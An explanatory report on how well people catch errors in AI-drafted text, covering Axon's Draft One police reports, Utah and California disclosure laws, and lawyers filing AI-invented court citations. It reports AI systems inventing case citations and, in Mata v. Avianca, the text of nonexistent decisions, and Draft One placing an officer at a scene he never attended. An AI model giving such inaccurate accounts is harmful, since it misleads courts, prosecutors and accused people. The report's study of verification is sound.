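These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including some used in law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect.

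Much of the software that drafts medical text may not fall under Article 14. A diagnostic system that counts as a medical device could be high-risk, but a program that only summarises a conversation might not count as a device. It is also unclear whether Article 14 covers a general chatbot that a physician consults on her own initiative, which is how the physicians in Lahore used ChatGPT.

A separate duty to help staff understand AI already applies. Training is sensible, but the first Lahore trial suggests that it is not enough. The physicians had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to question its output, but faulty advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse without the course. Teaching Skitka's students about automation bias also solved only part of the problem.

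Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and it is much easier to show that users know about automation bias than that they resist it. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to specify how companies can comply. They could require a manufacturer to plant errors in a sample of its system's output and report how often ordinary users catch the errors and how often they make correct output wrong. The first Lahore trial detected a large effect with only 44 physicians in one 75-minute session each, so such a test would be cheap compared with developing a medical device.

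## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, sells a program called Draft One that writes incident reports. The program can insert deliberate errors into its drafts and stop an officer from filing a report until they are gone. Researchers test physicians with planted errors in a similar way, but Draft One's errors are meant to be obvious, and a police department can switch them off.

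Mistakes in a police report can do harm long before a trial, because prosecutors use the report to decide whether to charge someone. FAS's *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* warns that an inaccurate report could lead to charges against an innocent person while the real offender goes unnoticed. The officer may also reread the report months later before testifying. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want to hear an officer testify, "The AI wrote that, I didn't."

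### From the recording to the signed report

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Draft One that transcribes the camera's audio and has the officer enter the type of incident, its severity and whether there was an arrest. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes a narrative in a standard order, from the background of the incident to the grounds for suspicion. According to Axon, the draft is ready within five minutes of the end of the recording.

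The program doesn't use the video, so a knife on the kitchen table will be missing from the draft unless somebody mentions it, just as an ambient scribe misses a rash that nobody describes. The officers in the study by Adams and colleagues therefore learned to say aloud what they saw and did, and to record a spoken summary. According to Axon's product card, *Draft One*, officers can now also give the software extra context during the incident or afterwards.

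The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, worries that reading a machine's account may contaminate an officer's memory. If the officer has already summarised the incident aloud on the recording, a lawyer can at least compare that summary with the report.

### Blanks, a signature and a nonsense sentence

Draft One has several checks, and departments can adjust some of them.

| Check | Required or optional |
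|---|---|
| Blanks that the officer must fill in or delete | Required |
| Signed statement that the officer has reviewed the report | Required |
| Use only for minor incidents and charges | Default setting |
| Minimum amount of text from the officer | Adjustable |
| Obvious errors that the officer must remove | Optional |

The blanks are instructions in square brackets, such as "[INSERT observations of the parking lot and surrounding area]". Axon tells the model to leave one wherever the report needs a detail that the transcript doesn't supply, which should reduce guessing. Officers can't copy the text into their records system until they have dealt with every blank, so they can't file a report with the gaps still marked, as some physicians did with dictated notes. But an officer can delete a blank without supplying the detail, and the model won't leave a blank where the transcript contains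 a wrong word.

A demonstration for Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* produced two errors of that kind. An intern at the police department in Arvada, Colorado, pretended to report a stolen car, spelled her name M-A-R-T-I-N-E-S and said she had left a vape pen in it. The draft had "Martinez" and a "bank pen". The officer corrected both, but he had spoken to her only minutes earlier and a reporter was watching.

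The Colorado police departments in Arvada and Westminster had switched off the inserted errors, while those in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used them. These four departments are not a representative sample, but journalist Tekendra Parmar found for Mother Jones that departments elsewhere had also turned off safeguards, according to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

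The inserted error is a nonsensical sentence, so an officer can find it by skimming. Removing it shows that someone looked through the draft, but not that they would notice a plausible error such as "Martinez". It might even teach officers to look for nonsense, although plausible errors are the most likely to go unnoticed.

Axon could insert realistic errors instead, such as a changed street number. The software could track each error, record whether the officer found it, and correct any missed errors before the report was filed. Departments would then learn what share of errors their officers catch in ordinary work. But a software fault could put a false statement into a criminal case. This is plausible because Axon has already told one department about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards at least three times. Running the test on old recordings during training would be safer.

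### A frog and an absent officer

In Heber City, Utah, Draft One produced a report in which an officer turned into a frog, a mistake anyone could notice without the recording. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the camera had picked up Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. "That's when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports," he said, as quoted in Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026).

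Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, described a more worrying error in a September 2024 memo, according to Criminal Legal News. In one report, Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. It is unclear who noticed the error, or whether the reporting officer had already signed the report. That officer should have known who was there, but a supervisor or prosecutor reading the report would have had no reason to question an extra name.

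The prosecutors announced that, for now, they would not accept narratives written with AI. They wrote that some errors "are so small that they will be missed in review". SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) gives a hypothetical example: a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband made an ambiguous movement, while one who reached "into" it may have been going for a gun.

Some errors may favor the suspect. An Arvada police spokesman told Westword that if someone under arrest threatened to kill the officer's family, the draft might say only that the person was upset about the arrest. That could omit evidence of a separate crime from the report.

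### Time saved

Adams and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of Draft One in 2024, with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They gave 42 officers the software, while 43 wrote reports as usual. The only outcome was the time from opening a report to submitting it, measured across 755 reports.

The software made no significant difference to how long reports took. In an analysis that reduces the influence of a few extremely long reports, those from officers with Draft One took about 2% less time. The margin of error runs from roughly 20% less to 20% more, which allows for a modest saving but rules out the 82% that Axon's publicity had quoted from an officer. A comparison using a year's 6,084 reports also found no significant saving.

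This may be partly because Draft One writes only the narrative. Officers still have to enter details of every person and piece of property involved, and many already use templates for common incidents. Checking the drafts also takes time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the software after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

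Keel, however, says that AI saves him six to eight hours a week, and Arvada's police estimate that it makes report writing 50 to 60% more efficient. Their experience may differ from Manchester's, but people's impressions of speed are unreliable, as they were for the translators who used TransType.

### Quality after the officer's review

In May 2026, Adams, Barter and colleagues published *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*, a study of report quality. They had 92 police supervisors from across the United States rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One. The supervisors had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports and did not know which of the 80 involved AI.

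| | Result for reports written with AI |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | No significant difference |
| Accuracy | Rated lower (p = 0.038) |
| Readability, measured by software | Lower |
| Share approved | About 22%, the same as for other reports |
| Supervisors' ability to identify them | No better than chance |

The difference in accuracy would move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. That is a substantial drop, but the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds because the researchers examined six qualities, and with six tests a p-value of 0.038 could easily arise by chance. The AI reports scored lower on all six, which is more suggestive, although a supervisor who dislikes a report will often mark it down on several qualities at once. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many of their statements the recordings contradict.

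Police reports have a second reviewer, as dictated medical notes once did. The supervisors in this study rated the AI reports as less accurate and less complete, but approved them just as often. So their review would not have kept the AI reports out of the files any more often than the others.

Axon's own study, *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, was more favorable. Twenty-four experts rated reports without knowing whether officers had used Draft One. According to Adams and colleagues' summary, the experts rated the Draft One reports higher for terminology and coherence and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. In both studies, the software didn't make reports more complete. The results differ mainly on whether it improves the prose, since supervisors may like polished wording that a jury would find harder to read.

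British police have tested a different program, which turns video interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that in the Hertfordshire evaluation, the statements were less readable than officers' own and the software produced hallucinations. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, puts the extra time at 18.5 minutes per incident.

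None of these studies reports how many of the machine's errors officers caught. The two studies of Draft One report quality did not grade the unedited drafts, and researchers could not retrieve them from Draft One later because it had not saved them.

### Why nobody could tell who wrote what

EFF (2025) examined police records and Axon's manuals and found that a draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained or what the officer changed. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

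Suppose a suspect says "yeah" while an officer is explaining an accusation, and the final report states that he admitted it. The software may have mistaken a "yeah" that only meant he was listening for an admission, or the officer may have changed "acknowledged" to "admitted". A defence lawyer with the recording can challenge the statement either way. But without the software's draft, she can't show whether the officer missed the software's error or introduced the error himself, and an officer who lied could blame the software.

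Axon replied in Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that officers remain fully responsible for their reports. It said Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of keeping only the final, approved report. Another Axon representative compared Draft One to a word processor, saying nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report.

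The comparison with a word processor is reasonable on responsibility, because an officer who signs a report is answerable for the whole text. But Draft One, unlike a word processor, generates text, and the first draft is the only direct evidence of what the software contributed. Running the recording through the software again is a poor substitute, because the model may word things differently the second time.

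Some departments could not find the reports written with Draft One. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months by searching for the disclosure it requires in each one.

### Disclosure in Utah, saved drafts in California

From 7 May 2025, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires any police report written wholly or partly with generative AI to say so, and its author to certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law doesn't require the department to keep the AI draft. Experienced supervisors could not recognise AI-assisted reports, so most readers probably need the disclosure to know that AI was used, though it doesn't show them which sentences to doubt.

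California went further with SB 524, which became law in October 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 524*). A report written with AI must name the program, state that AI wrote all or part of it, and include the officer's signature confirming that the facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it processed. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so a lawyer can't present the AI's mistakes as something the officer said.

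The law firm LCW told clients that departments had to adopt a policy by 1 January 2026 and keep all drafts. The law as enacted requires departments to keep only the first draft, which it defines as the one produced solely by AI. If an officer generates a second draft and works from that, the department can apparently discard it. Comparing the final report with the first draft would then give an inaccurate picture of what the officer changed.

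In 2026 Utah legislators proposed a bill, *S.B. 205*, to extend the state's disclosure rule to other kinds of AI. That August, according to SmarterArticles, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for reports and evidence, although the state had no law requiring them to disclose its use or keep the drafts. Evanston, one of the three, was testing Code Four, a competitor that uses the video as well as the audio. It might therefore record the knife on the table, but it could also misinterpret the video.

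California's rule could let auditors measure what share of the errors in a draft officers correct, a measurement that is missing for ambient scribes, whose recordings hospitals may delete. An auditor would compare the footage, the first draft and the signed report, though no one appears to have published a result yet. The auditor would also need the officer's help, because some true details can't be checked against the footage. If an officer added that a driver's breath smelled of alcohol, for example, the sentence would look unsupported.

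## Court filings with invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions by name and location. For example, "276 F.3d 659" means page 659 of volume 276 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*. Anyone with the right database can look up a cited decision in minutes. Under Rule 11 of the US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing also generally certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries and that existing law supports its arguments. An invented citation should therefore be one of the easiest machine errors to catch.

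The first well-known failure was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* describes how the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted text of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

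### Five false citations at a large firm

The sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the federal court for northern Alabama, shows how false citations can get past several experienced lawyers. The firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a prisoner's lawsuit. In May 2025 it filed two routine motions, one for permission to question the prisoner under oath and one to make him provide answers and documents.

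| Step | What the lawyer did | Why the false citations survived |
|---|---|---|
| Additions to the draft | A partner asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two points and inserted them | He looked up none of them |
| Revision | The lawyer who had drafted the motions checked the additions for grammar and typing errors | He did not normally check citations from his supervisors |
| Final approval | The head of the group skipped the first motion and replied within about 15 minutes on the second | He read mainly the facts and headings, because the partner had already reviewed it |
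| Signature | The drafter signed and filed both motions | He assumed the citations were sound |

The partner's additions were at least marked as changes in the first motion, but in the second they were in plain text, like the rest of the draft.

The lawyers caught none of the invented citations because none of them checked. Each relied on the group's understanding that whoever added a citation had checked it, which had apparently worked well until then. Butler Snow paid another firm to check the group's earlier work in Alabama's federal courts and the appeals court above them. Twenty-eight lawyers went through more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. It is easy to see why nobody in the group looked up every citation, since a colleague who had done so for two years would have found nothing wrong.

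The partner was also confident about the law and only wanted cases to cite for it. The firm later showed with real decisions that he was right. The judge called this "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, because doing so would encourage other lawyers who feel sure of their conclusions to skip the check.

The firm had required written permission and full checks for such use of AI since June 2023, and the partner knew this. The prisoner's lawyers exposed the false citations about a week after the first motion. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look for mistakes, but a medical note has no such hostile reader. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* calls checking the other side's citations a professional obligation as well as good strategy.

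Even a specific warning may not lead to a proper check. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in the federal court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, who put its research into a brief without asking where it came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

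The special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, could not confirm two of the citations and told the lawyers. They removed those two and sent back a revised brief that still contained about six errors. He wrote that the first version had persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had almost included invented material in his order.

### What a database of failures can show

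Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 worldwide by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from decisions. He normally adds a case to the database only if a court found or implied in a decision that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed.

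Most cases involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, counted the 1,492 US entries on 12 October 2026 and found that 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

The database contains only errors that lawyers missed before filing and somebody noticed afterwards. It leaves out invented citations that lawyers deleted from their drafts and those that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose invented citations from 600 drafts end up in the database. If 1,000 drafts contained such citations, lawyers caught the problem in at most 40% of those drafts, but if 60,000 did, lawyers may have caught it in 99%. The database would be the same in both cases, so a catch rate can't be calculated from it.

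No one knows how many filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California. But one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. If a third is roughly right for other courts, a couple of thousand known cases is a small number. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered".

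The missing total also makes it hard to compare groups of lawyers. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 US cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices responsible, 90% were solo practices or firms with at most 25 lawyers. These lawyers may check less because they have less help, but small practices also make up much of the profession. A large firm is more likely to have a second lawyer who might catch an invented citation before filing, though two such lawyers at Butler Snow failed to do so.

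The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. That is plausible, but courts may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem, and a decision can come months after a filing. The errors may be changing too. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February decision by the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi). The court observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements of law, which are harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist.

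### Law students with and without AI

A trial avoids this difficulty because the researchers see all the finished work, good and bad. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 students at two US law schools six realistic tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to the University of Michigan's law magazine, Law Quadrangle (2025). O1-preview is a 2024 model that works through a problem before it answers. Vincent AI first retrieves real legal sources and bases its answer on them.

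| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | Better | Better, with deeper analysis |
| Productivity, in the five tasks with a clear gain | 38% to 115% higher | 34% to 140% higher |
| Invented material | About the same | More |

Productivity here combines quality and speed. In an earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

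The last row of the table counts the invented material left in the students' finished work. Students who used o1-preview could change or reject anything it wrote, yet they handed in more invented material than students without AI. Students who used Vincent AI did not. This suggests that giving the software real sources prevented errors that the students' own review missed. But the two tools differed in other ways too, and the trial did not grade their unedited output, so it doesn't show how many inventions the students removed. Both tools are now old.

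Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota posted a further trial in April 2026, according to Midwest Frontier AI. It involved about 100 students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. But understanding the law does not protect against invented citations, since the partner at Butler Snow understood the principles well enough and still cited five false authorities for them.

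### Fines, suspensions and certificates

Judges' responses have varied widely. Among US lawyers' cases that involved money, Vaquill AI found a median payment of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. In June 2026 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, in the western United States, suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. By contrast, UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of wrong citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

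In Alabama, the judge publicly reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and reported them to the state bar. She wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite".

Her argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Cases rose after the *Mata* fine, but so did the use of AI, and cases might have risen faster without the fine. The fall in 2026 doesn't show that harsher penalties work either, since the tools improved at the same time.

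Some courts have tried to prevent the errors with rules. The Fifth Circuit proposed requiring filers to certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare a document or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy, according to eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026). The court then decided not to adopt the rule.

Such a certificate might not have stopped the false citations in Alabama or California. The lawyer who signed the Alabama motions did not know that his supervisor had used ChatGPT, and the K&L Gates lawyers did not know that their research came from AI. They could all have certified in good faith that no AI was used. A rule that the signer must look up every citation, whoever added it, would cover both cases. Butler Snow promised to do this kind of check before every filing.

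No study appears to have tested whether certification rules change what lawyers do. Pfefferkorn notes that invented citations kept appearing despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses, but this doesn't show how many errors those measures prevented. Researchers could compare random samples of filings from courts with and without a rule and look up every citation. That would also reveal invented citations that neither the judge nor the other side had noticed.

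### Looking up every citation by machine

At five minutes each, checking all 27 citations in the California brief would have taken more than two hours. A lawyer who checks only some of them can easily miss the invented ones. If one of 20 citations is invented and she looks up five, she has a one in four chance of finding it. Checking any one citation would have exposed the first Alabama motion, because the partner had inserted four false citations in a row. Newer models, however, mix invented citations with many real ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain one or two invented ones on average.

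Software can check all 20 and isn't subject to boredom. Liu and colleagues tested this by planting errors in 1,300 passages, most of them from real appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021. The best checker was GPT-5 with search access to legal databases and the web.

| Planted error | Share caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|
| Case that does not exist | 100% |
| Citation that leads to a different case | 97.1% |
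| Real case that does not support the point | 84.0% |
| Wrong words in a quotation | 82.6% |
| Wrong page number | 18.2% |
| All errors | 82.8% |

Without search, GPT-5 caught nearly 20 percentage points fewer. It did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official pagination.

No lawyers checked the same passages, so the test doesn't directly compare them with GPT-5. But GPT-5 also found more than ten genuine mistakes that the briefs' human authors had missed, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659", which few lawyers would notice by reading. A checker that flagged everything would catch every error, so a court would also need to know how often the software rejects sound citations.

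Detecting the simplest error, a case that does not exist, doesn't require a language model. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the non-profit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. A second model that checks medical advice may share the first model's mistake, but a database of real decisions does not contain the cases that ChatGPT made up. It can also lack real cases, so a citation missing from it is not necessarily false. Four of the five false citations in Alabama used numbers from Westlaw, a paid database. Butler Snow's lawyers had access to it, but many people who represent themselves do not.

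Courts could run such a check on every filing as it arrives and ask for corrections before a judge reads it. This would help self-represented people most, since they have no colleague to review their work. Liu and colleagues suggest automated screening of this kind and propose that clerks use the time saved to help people through the process.

A clean result would still leave a lawyer with the harder part of the review. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions since overturned. Specialised databases can flag overturned decisions, but a lawyer has to know the case and compare the draft with the client's earlier arguments to notice that one is missing.
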